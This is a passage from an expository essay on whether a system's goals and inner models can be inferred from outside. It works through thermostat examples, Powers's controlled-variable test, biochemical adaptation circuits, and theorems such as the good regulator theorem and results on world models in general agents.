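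Block imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which at least one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might use those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

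*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One obvious weakness in that behaviour is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour. But Block points out that the programmers could prepare for a longer test, and that people can't go on indefinitely either, since no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

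### Does the table have a goal?

Block's argument is harder to apply to goals, because an ordinary thermostat is already a table with two rows. If the thermostat has a goal, it is hard to see why a device that does the same thing with 2,097,150 rows would lack one. With a thermometer and a heater attached, the large table is also part of a feedback loop, so Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have reason to call its behaviour purposeful until the table runs out.

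The fact that programmers supplied the table's answers also matters little, because heater F's goal came from outside too. Block objected that the machine's intelligence came from its programmers, but machines normally get their goals from outside.

A robot that imitated a hunting falcon by looking up its movements in a table would be a harder case. It would turn when its prey turned, for every series of sights the programmers had listed. Under Okasha's proposal, it would have no goal unless an inner state represented the prey as something to catch and helped to produce the turns. Jonas would say that it had no hunger. Dennett would probably say that it had the goal, since we could predict its flight far better by assuming it was after the pigeon than by reading the table. The example shows that those who deny the robot a goal can't be relying on its behaviour, though it doesn't settle which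 view of goals is right.

A common reply is that such tables couldn't exist. Even the thermostat's table doubles in size with each further reading. To cover 265 readings, which take less than four and a half hours, it would need about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. Block made a similar estimate for his own machine, supposing that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations.

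Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that critics could change the definition of intelligence to exclude methods whose demands grow explosively, but they would then be admitting that internal processing matters. Someone who says that goals consist entirely in behaviour, but excludes the falcon robot because of its table, makes the same admission.

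The size of the table matters a great deal, however, to someone testing an actual box. Suppose the maker seals the casing, and the experimenter then chooses each thermostat reading by tossing a coin and feeds it in directly. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible series of 100 readings, so a table of a billion billion complete series would have less than one chance in a trillion of containing the one that came up. If the box still responds correctly throughout, it is almost certainly using something more compact than a list of histories. The test can therefore rule out every table of feasible size, although it can't show which compact method the box uses.

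### What size and simplicity can settle

Equivalent machines always give the same outputs, so no number of tests can distinguish them. If having a goal depends on a difference between two such machines, testing can't reveal whether a machine has one, even if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. Moore's impostor, however, eventually behaves differently, so the experimenter can exclude it if he knows a small enough limit and has time for the necessary tests.

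With most real boxes he has neither, so he relies on simplicity. He prefers heater F to the heater with a counter because nothing in the record requires a counter. This is usually sensible for a pendulum or a bacterium, where a change timed to begin just after the experiment would be an extraordinary coincidence. It is less safe when someone had a reason to build in a delay. Trial software often works exactly like the full version for 30 days and then stops, and a customer who tested it for 29 days and preferred the simpler explanation would wrongly conclude that it was the full version.

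## Can well-chosen disturbances reveal control?

No test can rule out a change timed to begin after the test ends. But two systems usually look alike because nobody has disturbed them in a way that would distinguish them. Heaters F and S produced the same log all winter because only the weather varied. An experimenter could tell them apart in a few minutes by opening a window.

### Opening a window

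Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, both rooms are at 20, and both heaters are adding 15 degrees. The experimenter opens a window in each room, so *D* is −3 and both rooms fall to 17. F senses the room temperature and raises its heat by half the shortfall at each step. S senses only the outdoor temperature, which has not changed.

| | F's heat | F's room | S's heat | S's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
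| Before | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Window opens | 15 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| One step later | 16.5 | 18.5 | 15 | 17 |
| Two steps later | 17.25 | 19.25 | 15 | 17 |
| Settled | 18 | 20 | 15 | 17 |

Opening the window rules out S, but not heater W, a copy of S with an added window sensor. When the window opens, W's target output rises from 15 degrees to 18, and its slow valve makes up half the remaining difference at each step. Its heat goes from 15 to 16.5, then to 17.25, and eventually to 18, exactly as F's does. As long as an open window always lowers the temperature by three degrees, no pattern of opening and closing it will distinguish F from W.

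The experimenter has to find a disturbance that W's sensors don't detect. With the window shut, he could light an oven that warms the room by two degrees. F cuts its heat to 13, while W goes on adding 15 and the room rises to 22. Or he could wait for a windy night, when an open window cools the room by four degrees. W still adds 18, which leaves the room at 19. He could also put sludge in the radiator so that only 80 per cent of the heat gets through. With the window shut, F then calls for 18.75 degrees so that 15 arrive, while W calls for 15, of which 12 arrive, and the room settles at 17.

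An engineer could deal with each of these disturbances by adding another sensor. If a heater has held its room at 20 degrees through twenty varied disturbances, it either responds to the room's temperature or has a sensor for everything the experimenter thought of. The second explanation becomes less plausible as the disturbances get stranger, much as a table of stored answers becomes a less plausible explanation for correct answers when the questions are chosen by coin toss.

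Yin (2013) makes a stronger claim in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*. He imagines a thermostat that predicts disturbances from cues such as the time of year and the colour of the leaves outside, and says that it could not control the room's temperature even with a very powerful computer. S is a counterexample, since it holds its room at exactly 20 as long as only the weather varies.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

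William Powers, who came to psychology from physics and engineering, thought that people and animals act to keep their perceptions close to values that they set internally. He developed a test for finding out which variables they control. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, gives it in five steps, which he takes from Philip Runkel:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling, preferably a measurable one.
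2. Apply disturbances that ought to change this variable if nothing is controlling it.
3. Measure how much it actually changes.
4. If it changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong, so try another.
5. If none of the disturbances has the expected effect, the system is controlling the variable.

Powers added a check. A system can control only what it senses, so blocking its view of the variable should end the control.

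Marken gives the example of a fugitive who suspects that the car behind is tailing him. He can't tell it from a car that happens to be taking the same route until he makes a few random turns. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a Mr Smith walking down the street for an unknown reason. Someone who guesses that he is out for exercise could offer him a lift, and if he accepts, the guess looks wrong. Someone who thinks Mr Smith wants a newspaper could tell him that the corner shop has run out but a machine in the other direction still has some, and see whether he turns round.

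A 1978 paper in Powers's *Living Control Systems* describes how he tried the test in the laboratory. A person sat at a screen holding a control stick. Four cursors, shown as short bars of light, moved up and down side by side, and a computer applied a separate random disturbance to each. The stick moved all four by the same amount, with the first and third going in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Powers asked the person to choose any one cursor and hold it still.

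To find out which one the person had chosen, Powers compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the movements of the stick had been unrelated to the disturbance:

stability factor = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

A cursor that nobody is controlling should score about 0. The one the person was controlling typically scored between −4 and −9, so it strayed only a fifth to a tenth as far as it would have by chance. The other cursors scored between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to 0 on ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering any or all of the others had no effect.

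He then asked people to hold some *other* aspect of the display constant. Most were baffled at first, but eventually they found possibilities such as keeping the first and fourth cursors level with each other. The two cursors then wandered up and down together. If the disturbances are equally large and independent, a tester who considered only single cursors would get an unimpressive stability factor of about −0.7 for each of the two, although the person is controlling the difference between them almost perfectly. Powers counted 16 aspects of the display that a person could hold constant, though only one at a time. The stick always affected all 16, so a tester can't tell which one the person is holding constant until they compare the stick's movements with the right variable.

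The test therefore depends on good guesses about what is being controlled. Marken's example is a 2004 study in which Shaffer and colleagues used it to find out how dogs catch Frisbees. One hypothesis, from baseball research, was that a catcher runs so that the object appears to travel in a straight line across its field of view. Frisbees swerve, and Shaffer and colleagues filmed each catch to see how the path would have looked to the dog. The apparent path was not straight, so the dogs could not have been controlling its straightness. They then suggested that catchers keep the path straight in separate segments. Other researchers think that catchers control how fast the object seems to rise, or how quickly that speed changes.

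Two guesses about what a person is controlling can also fit the same responses to disturbances. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a moving target may be controlling the vertical gap between them or the angle of the line that joins them. Both are zero at the same moments, so moving the target up and down is a poor way to tell which is controlled. Moving it further to one side is better, because a given gap then makes a smaller angle, and a person controlling the angle will tolerate a larger gap.

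### The behavioural illusion

Many psychologists work differently. They vary a stimulus, record the response and look for a rule that connects the two. Powers argued that with a good controller this procedure reveals little about the organism. A simple version of his argument uses two equations:

*i* = *ko* + *d*

*o* = *G*(*r* − *i*)

In the experiment with the stick, *i* is the position of a cursor, *o* is the position of the stick and *d* is the disturbance. The number *k* is how far the cursor moves for each unit of stick movement. The person wants the cursor at *r*, and *G* is how strongly he reacts when it is somewhere else. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

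*o* = *G*(*r* − *d*) / (1 + *Gk*)

Let *r* be 10 and *d* be 4.

| *k* (the apparatus) | *G* (the person) | *o* (the stick) | *i* (the cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.94 | 9.94 |
| 1 | 200 | 5.97 | 9.97 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.99 | 9.97 |

Replacing the person with one who reacts twice as strongly changes the stick's position, *o*, by half of one per cent. Making the stick twice as powerful halves *o*. As *G* gets larger, *o* approaches (*r* − *d*)/*k*, which doesn't contain *G*. An experimenter who plots the stick's position against the disturbance will get a very regular line and may mistake its slope for a property of the person, when it is a property of the stick. Powers called this the behavioural illusion.

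He demonstrated this by programming the computer so that, for each unit of distance from its central position, the stick had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as in the middle. The plot of stick position against disturbance became a curve, the inverse of the function he had programmed. People still kept the cursor close to where they wanted it, within about 2 per cent of the full scale, and most noticed nothing unusual. A psychologist who didn't know about the program could easily have reported the curve as a law of human behaviour.

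The correlations in these experiments are just as misleading. The stick's position usually correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the person could not see. The cursor, which the person could see and was controlling, usually correlated below 0.1 with either of them. By the usual standards, an experimenter would dismiss the cursor as irrelevant. Yin gives the example of holding an umbrella upright in a wind. The arm's pull matches the wind's push, so the nervous system seems to turn wind into muscle contraction. But the match depends on both forces acting on the umbrella, and it disappears if the person stops caring whether the umbrella is upright.

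Powers thought the illusion also affected experiments on animals. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet for every ten presses of a lever. If it tries to get two pellets a minute, it will press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it will press 40 times a minute, and the experimenter may conclude that harder work makes rats more energetic. If the experimenter goes back to ten presses and also gives the rat one free pellet each minute, it will press only ten times a minute. All three figures follow from the schedule and the rat's preferred rate of eating. The reasoning must fail when a pellet takes too many presses, though, because a rat can press only so fast.

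The illusion is less of a problem for studying goals than for studying mechanisms. The cursor stays near 10 in all three rows of the table, so the experiment gives a good estimate of the person's target but a poor one of how he reaches it. With weak controllers the opposite is true. If *k* is 1 and *G* rises from 1 to 2, the stick moves from 3 to 4, but the cursor stays short of 10, at 7 and then 8, which makes the target harder to guess.

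Neither equation requires a sensor. A spring pulls with a force proportional to its distance from its resting point, so a stiff spring obeys the second equation with a large *G*. If a hidden spring joins a trolley to a wall, a push will move the trolley much less than it would move a free one, and an experimenter who expected a free trolley might conclude that it was controlling its position. A plain spring stays slightly displaced under a steady push, so an exact return to the starting point would count against one, but some real controllers stay slightly displaced too. Powers's cardboard strip is a better check, because covering things up doesn't weaken a spring. But the experimenter has to be able to reach the sensors, which may be inside if the box is sealed.

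Engineers face a related problem when they measure *G* while the loop is running. Suppose that *k* is 1, the disturbance *d* stays at 4 and the person's hand trembles. Each tremor moves the stick and the cursor slightly, by the same amount and in the same direction. An engineer who plots stick against cursor will find a slope of +1, which describes the apparatus rather than the person's own rule, whose slope is −100. Recording for longer won't help, because the tremor causes the movements of both. So the engineer adds an outside signal that the tremor can't have caused. If she raises *d* from 4 to 6, the stick falls by about 1.98 and the cursor rises by about 0.0198, and dividing the stick's change by the cursor's gives −100. The cursor's change is so small that she may have to repeat the signal many times to distinguish it from the effect of the tremor.

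### Two ways back to baseline

Biology has a case similar to heaters F and W. Many cells respond when a stimulus changes and then return to their earlier level of activity while the stimulus stays at its new value. This is called adaptation. *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) looked for every small network of enzymes that could do it. Each network had an enzyme A that received the input, an enzyme C that gave the output, and a third enzyme, B. There are nine possible links, including links from an enzyme to itself, and each can activate, inhibit or be absent. This allows 19,683 networks, as *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* notes. Ma and colleagues studied the 16,038 in which the input could reach the output, and simulated each with 10,000 sets of reaction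 constants.

In most of these simulations, the input rose by 20 per cent. To pass, a circuit's output had to change by more than 20 per cent and then settle within 2 per cent of its original level. Only about one in 10,000 of the 160 million circuits passed. In 395 networks, more than ten of the 10,000 sets of constants produced circuits that passed, and all 395 networks contained at least one of two designs.

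One design is a negative feedback loop. In a typical example, C activates B and B inhibits C. With suitable constants, B increases whenever C is above a certain level and decreases whenever C is below it. B can therefore stop changing only when C returns to that level, whatever the input is. Ma and colleagues placed 166 of the networks in this class.

The other 229 rely on feedforward. In the simplest case, A activates both B and C, and B inhibits C. The level of active B settles in proportion to that of active A, so a stronger input eventually increases the activation and inhibition of C by the same proportion, and the two cancel out. C responds at first because B takes time to catch up. Some of these networks also contain feedback loops, but the simplest have none, and nothing in them responds to the level of C.

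So a return to baseline does not show that a cell is monitoring its own output. In *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, Araujo and Liotta (2023) found that every reaction network capable of adaptation, whatever its size, uses some form of integral control, in which something accumulates for as long as an error lasts. Because this holds for all such networks, seeing a cell adapt doesn't tell a biologist which of the two designs it has.

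A rhythmic stimulus can reveal control better than a single change can. *Oscillatory stimuli differentiate adapting circuit topologies* (Rahi, Larsch and colleagues, 2017) uses computer tests and mathematical proofs to identify two behaviours that feedback loops can produce and feedforward loops cannot. One is period skipping. If a stimulus arrives every 10 seconds, for example, a feedback loop may respond only every 20 seconds, because the effects of one response are still holding it back when the next stimulus arrives. The other is that, in some feedback loops, the time the circuit needs before it can respond again stays stable when the experimenter makes each stimulus longer or shorter.

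Rahi and colleagues used these signs to identify the circuit that dominates the timing of the cell cycle in yeast. They also found a feedback loop involving calcium in AWA neurons, which the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* needs to steer by chemical signals. This loop would have been difficult to detect by other means.

The stimulus period has to suit the circuit. *Adaptive information processing of network modules to dynamic and spatial stimuli* points out that if the stimulus varies very slowly, an adapting circuit keeps up with it and the output hardly changes. If the stimulus varies very fast, the circuit responds only to the average, so the output is again almost steady. Skipping is therefore evidence for feedback, but a biologist who sees none doesn't have good evidence for feedforward, because the period may be wrong or the circuit may have a feedback loop that never skips.

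Skipping, where it occurs, partly answers the worry that feedback can disappear when someone chooses different variables, as it did in Ashby's systems A and B. Relabelling the inside of a cell cannot turn a response every 20 seconds into one every 10. If feedforward loops of the kind Rahi and colleagues studied never skip, then a cell that skips is not such a loop under any choice of variables.

But the method would not distinguish F from W. Both heaters follow linear rules, and a stable linear system settles into the same period as its input. Opening and closing the window every ten minutes would make the output of both heaters rise and fall every ten minutes, by identical amounts.

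### Changing what actions do

An experimenter can also change what the heater's actions achieve, as the sludge in the radiator did, without disturbing the room itself. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes of this kind to define agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the ideal size for blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

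Kenton and colleagues use a causal graph to describe a situation and distinguish two kinds of intervention. One sets a variable, for example by cooling a room to 17 degrees. The other changes a mechanism, such as how much the room warms up for each unit of heat. They define agents as systems whose policies respond to certain changes in mechanisms.

An experimenter can make many of these changes without opening the box. He can fit a smaller radiator, or change the effect of a stick on a cursor, as Powers did. Showing that the *policy* has changed is harder. When *k* doubled in the table above, *G*, *r* and the rule stayed the same, although the stick's move from 5.94 to 2.99 looks like adaptation. The experimenter would have to work out the rule before and after the change, using outside signals as the engineer did.

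Reversing the effect of an action is a more severe test. Suppose someone replaces F's radiator with a cooler, so that calling for more heat makes the room colder. When the room drops to 19, F calls for more heat, the room gets colder, and F ends up at its maximum. A person working the valve by hand would soon learn to turn it the other way. Powers tried something similar by reversing the effect of the stick near the middle of the screen. A few people complained that the handle had broken, but they coped by jumping quickly across the reversed region to where the stick worked normally. A computer simulation with a fixed rule did the same, so coping with a reversal doesn't show that a system has changed its policy.

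The definition can also help to separate ends from means. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a policy still responds to changes in a variable's mechanism when that variable no longer affects anything else. Suppose the saver whose retirement plans all depend on her bank balance is guaranteed a fixed retirement income whatever she saves, and her balance has no other use. If she still changes her saving habits when the interest rate changes, the balance is one of her goals. An experimenter could run this test from outside because the bank account is outside her. He couldn't run it on a variable inside a sealed box, such as the charge of a hidden battery, unless one of the box's inputs happened to control that variable.

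Heaters F and S are difficult for the definition because their rules are fixed before they leave the factory, and nothing that happens in the room will change them. But the engineer would have reversed F's rule if radiators cooled rooms, and would have given S the formula *H* = (20 − *O*)/2 if each unit of heat warmed a room by two degrees. Both heaters are agents if the engineer's choices count as part of how a heater adapts, and otherwise neither is. Either way, the definition puts F and S in the same class, although opening a window shows the difference between them at once. To test whether the design would have been different, an experimenter would have to take a new kind of radiator to the factory and see what heater the engineer built for it, rather than experiment on the box.

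## Does successful regulation prove an inner model?

If only one kind of mechanism could perform as well as the box does, an experimenter could identify it without opening the casing. Several theorems are meant to support a similar inference, that a system which does well enough at some task must contain a model of its surroundings, or be one. How much this reveals about the mechanism depends on how the theorem defines success and a model.

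### The good regulator theorem

Ashby proved the best known of these theorems with Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They took their variables from Sommerhoff. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, but heater S also fits the scheme, with the outdoor temperature as the rest of the system.

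| Variable | The hunter |
|---|---|
| Disturbances | the bird's angle, the wind, the light, the hunter's posture |
| Rest of the system | the movements of bird and gun |
| Regulator | events in the hunter's brain |
| Outcomes | hits and misses |
| Good outcomes | hits |

Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible, regardless of which outcomes they had listed as good. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them, where *p* is the probability of each. A room that is at 20 degrees 90 per cent of the time and at 19 for the rest has an entropy of 0.47 bits. At 95 per cent the entropy falls to 0.29 bits, and for a room that never varies it is zero. Entropy also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

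The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator must produce the same outcome every time the rest of the system is in a given state. Suppose that when it is 5 degrees outside, a heater sometimes adds 15 degrees and sometimes 14, so the room is sometimes at 20 and sometimes at 19. If 20 is the more common temperature overall, the heater is not optimal, because always adding 15 on such days would lower the entropy. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy.

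Several responses might still lead to that outcome. Keeping only one makes the regulator simpler and no less successful, and leaves a rule that gives one response for each state of the system. Heater S's formula, *H* = 20 − *O*, is such a rule. Conant and Ashby called a regulator with such a rule a model of the system, because its actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping". They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment.

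### What the title claims and what the proof gives

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, thought the original paper on the Good Regulator Theorem might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state. The regulator therefore never has to work anything out, and a device that just copies its input would count as a model.

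Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that the rule can assign the same action to every state of the system, and so ignore the system entirely. For example, in a cellar too deep for the weather to affect, a heater that always adds 10 degrees keeps the temperature perfectly steady. "Add 10 whatever the weather" is a mapping from weather to action, so by Conant and Ashby's definition this heater models the weather.

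Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator could be optimal without being a model if it was needlessly complicated. An experimenter who finds that a sealed box regulates perfectly would therefore also need to know that the box was as simple as possible before concluding that it was a model.

The theorem is no better at revealing goals. A heater with the formula *H* = 12 − *O* would keep its room at exactly 12 degrees on colder days and score as well as S, even if its owner wanted 20. The theorem also favours S over F as long as only the weather varies. Conant and Ashby considered feedback a primitive method, because it cannot act until an error appears and so cannot bring the entropy to zero. They preferred the method a cow uses in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin detects the cold, so its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

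Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator readings from which it could deduce the system's state, instead of the state itself. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves *as if* it worked out the state and responded only to that. But a table that went straight from readings to responses would behave the same way, so this still doesn't show that anything inside the regulator represents the state. If the readings leave some doubt, the regulator behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state. For this version Wentworth replaced low entropy with maximum expected utility, which brings back the idea that some outcomes are better than others.

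To show that a regulator must contain a model, he supposed that information arrives in two rounds. Imagine a caretaker who studies the weather data in the evening, writes a note and throws the data away. In the morning someone gives him a task, and he has only the note to go by. If the task is always to set the boiler, the note need only contain a boiler setting. But he may also have to decide whether to grit the paths, move the plants indoors or cancel a football match. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of tomorrow's temperatures would change the best answer to at least one of them. Then the note must be different whenever those probabilities are different, so it must record, in some code, exactly how probable each temperature is. If the note also has to be as short as possible, it should contain nothing else.

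This note deserves to be called a model. The conclusion follows only if the caretaker acts optimally, faces a wide enough range of tasks and keeps his note as short as possible. An outside observer could vary the tasks and test how well he performs, but would have to look at the note to find out whether it was as short as possible.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more exact result in control engineering in 1976. According to the summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a controller that completely cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The result applies to linear systems whose rules do not change with time. The cancellation must also be robust, meaning that it survives changes in the system's parameters.

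Heater F illustrates this for constant disturbances, such as an open window. The simplest process that can generate a constant disturbance is a quantity that keeps whatever value it has. F contains such a quantity, its heat setting. At each step F adds half the shortfall to the setting, so the setting holds its value when the room is at exactly 20 and changes otherwise.

If each unit of heat warms the room by *k* degrees, heater F brings the room to 20 for any *k* between 0 and 4, although a high *k* makes it overshoot first. Heater W, which senses the weather and the window, needs *k* to be exactly 1 on a cold day. This is why sludge in the radiator exposed W but not F.

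F does less well if the outside temperature falls one degree at every step. It then has to add one more degree each time, which it does only while the room is two degrees too cold, so the room stays at 18. To hold 20, the heater would have to store a second quantity, the rate at which to raise the heat, and keep using it when the error was zero. It would then contain a process that changes steadily, as the outside temperature does. To cancel a smooth daily cycle completely, it would need an internal process that could oscillate once a day.

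An experimenter can use the principle in reverse. If a linear heater returns its room to exactly 20 with a weaker radiator, in a draughtier room and with more furniture, it very probably contains a quantity that accumulates the room's error. A single exact return is much weaker evidence, because someone may have tuned the heater to its surroundings. The choice of parameters to change also matters. Making the valve slower would not affect where W's room settles, so W could pass that test.

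The return also has to be exact. In the stick experiment, the person who reacted with a strength of 100 brought the cursor to 9.94 when the target was 10. The equations for that person contain no accumulator, but an experimenter who could measure only to the nearest per cent might infer one.

Ruffini notes that there is no equally general result for nonlinear systems. His own theorem is not restricted to linear systems because it defines success differently. It compares a readout from the world with the regulator on and off, measuring the complexity of each readout by the length of the shortest program that would print it. The more the regulator reduces this complexity, the more information it and the world should share. For any particular pair of regulator and world, the upper limit on the pair's probability halves with each bit by which the shared information falls short of the reduction.

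Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator is very unlikely to share little information with its world, but this does not clearly follow. Someone who unplugs a noisy machine turns a complex readout into a blank one without knowing anything about the noise. Any one regulator that shares little information with its world is improbable, but there are so many possible ones that their combined probability need not be small.

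### Bacteria that adapt

In 2000, Yi and colleagues used the engineers' reasoning to infer a mechanism inside a bacterium. *E. coli* adapts to a constant level of attractant by returning to its usual rate of tumbling. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations*, Yi and colleagues showed that this adaptation results from integral feedback.

The quantity that accumulates the error is a set of chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the cell's receptors. When attractant binds to the receptors they become less active, and the cell tumbles less. An enzyme called CheR adds tags, which make the receptors more active again, and another called CheB removes them. In a simple model, CheR adds tags at a constant rate *a*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate of *b* times the activity. The number of tags then stops changing only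 when

activity = *a* / *b*

The amount of attractant does not appear in this formula, so the activity returns to the same level regardless of the amount. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the central properties of the arrangement depend only on how the cell adds and removes tags, not on the later steps between the receptors and the motor. More CheR would change *a* and therefore the resting level, but the cell would still return to that new level after each change in attractant.

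The inference again depends on robustness. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* notes that cells can also keep a quantity steady through finely tuned reaction rates. A cell that relied on fine tuning would no longer show exact adaptation if the amounts of its proteins changed. But feedforward circuits can adapt too, so biologists need to make changes that would stop such a circuit from adapting. It is also hard to establish that adaptation is exact. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell.

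Even if the inference is right, it identifies a quantity that the cell regulates. Few people would call steady receptor activity the bacterium's goal. Returning to the same level of activity helps the cell find food by letting it respond to the next change in concentration.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require much more of a system than regulation, and they reach a stronger conclusion. They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a series of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance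 of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 70 per cent of the time, and a tester wants to work out this figure from the robot's choices. The tester gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then pick up the cup at most *r* times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and then pick it up more than *r* times. A robot that chooses perfectly will press the button that gives it the better chance of achieving the goal.

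| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

The robot switches from blue to red when *r* reaches 7, so its chance of picking up the cup is about 0.7. The tester needs to see only which button it presses. By repeating this for every state, action and possible next state, he can build a model that predicts how the whole environment will respond to the agent's actions. If *p* is the true probability of a transition, the error in his estimate is at most

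√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

When *p* is 0.7, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0065 for one that can handle 10,001 steps. For an agent with only half the best possible chance of success, the error at 101 steps is at most 0.092.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

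The range of goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is perfect at goals for the very next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities, since it only has to know which action is best. An agent with a single long-term goal reveals a little more. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* shows that if an agent maximises one fixed reward, learning its best action in each state provides log₂ *m* bits per state, where *m* is the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits in total, whereas a full description of the environment would require 1,900 independent probabilities.

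*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one of the 2026 replies that tested the assumptions, proved that an imperfect agent that considers only its current state cannot stay within any fixed failure rate on goals of every length. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the error is less than 0.04 for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 50 steps. But the tester must already know the true probability, because the method checks the agent's choices against it.

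In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see everything. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can carry out these goals by moving at random for as long as it takes, and needs knowledge only for its first choice between red and blue. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of what is really there. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe, assuming that the tester can repeatedly reset the situation, which would be impossible with Ashby's exploding mine.

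Richens and colleagues say that the model is in the agent's policy, but that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A table that listed "blue" or "red" for each value of *r* would pass the gripper test, and the tester could extract 0.7 from it too.

The tester also has to supply the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which infers a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour and goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the behaviour and a model. Someone watching a sealed box that accepts no instructions has only its behaviour, and would have to guess the goal to use the first method or the model to use the second.

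### What a heater believes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that every good regulator has a model, but only in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one. The observer decides which states of the system and its surroundings are good. The system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay in good states forever. They showed that a system is a good regulator exactly when the observer can attribute to it beliefs that change consistently with what it senses and always imply that its goal is being met.

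Take heater F on a day with a constant outdoor temperature, and count any room temperature from 19 to 21 as good. While F is adding 15 degrees, the observer can say that F believes it is between 4 and 6 degrees outside, because 15 degrees of heat gives a good room temperature only in that range. Then the thermometer reads 19. A perfect reasoner would conclude that it is exactly 4 degrees outside. F raises its heat to 15.5, so by the same rule the observer can now say that F believes it is between 3.5 and 5.5 degrees outside. This belief is vaguer than the perfect reasoner's but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget some of what it has learned.

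The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which an observer can describe as permanently believing that the door is open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because the belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs depend on each new clue. Most regulators fall somewhere between the two, and the theorem doesn't measure how close a given regulator is to either.

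The observer chooses the boundary between the system and its surroundings, the system's goal, and the beliefs to attribute to it. Virgo and colleagues agree with Dennett that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but they hold that the observer imposes the goal. Their theorem can't show that a regulator has a goal, because the observer assumed one at the start. The theorem doesn't conflict with Richens and colleagues' result, which concerns agents that can pursue many goals on request and so doesn't cover a doorstop.

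### The Watt governor

The governor that Nagel used as an example of goal-directedness has also become a test case for inner models. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 argument that Watt's governor regulates a steam engine without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and move the valve. The governor's arms, spindle and valve push on one another, without using symbols or performing any of those steps.

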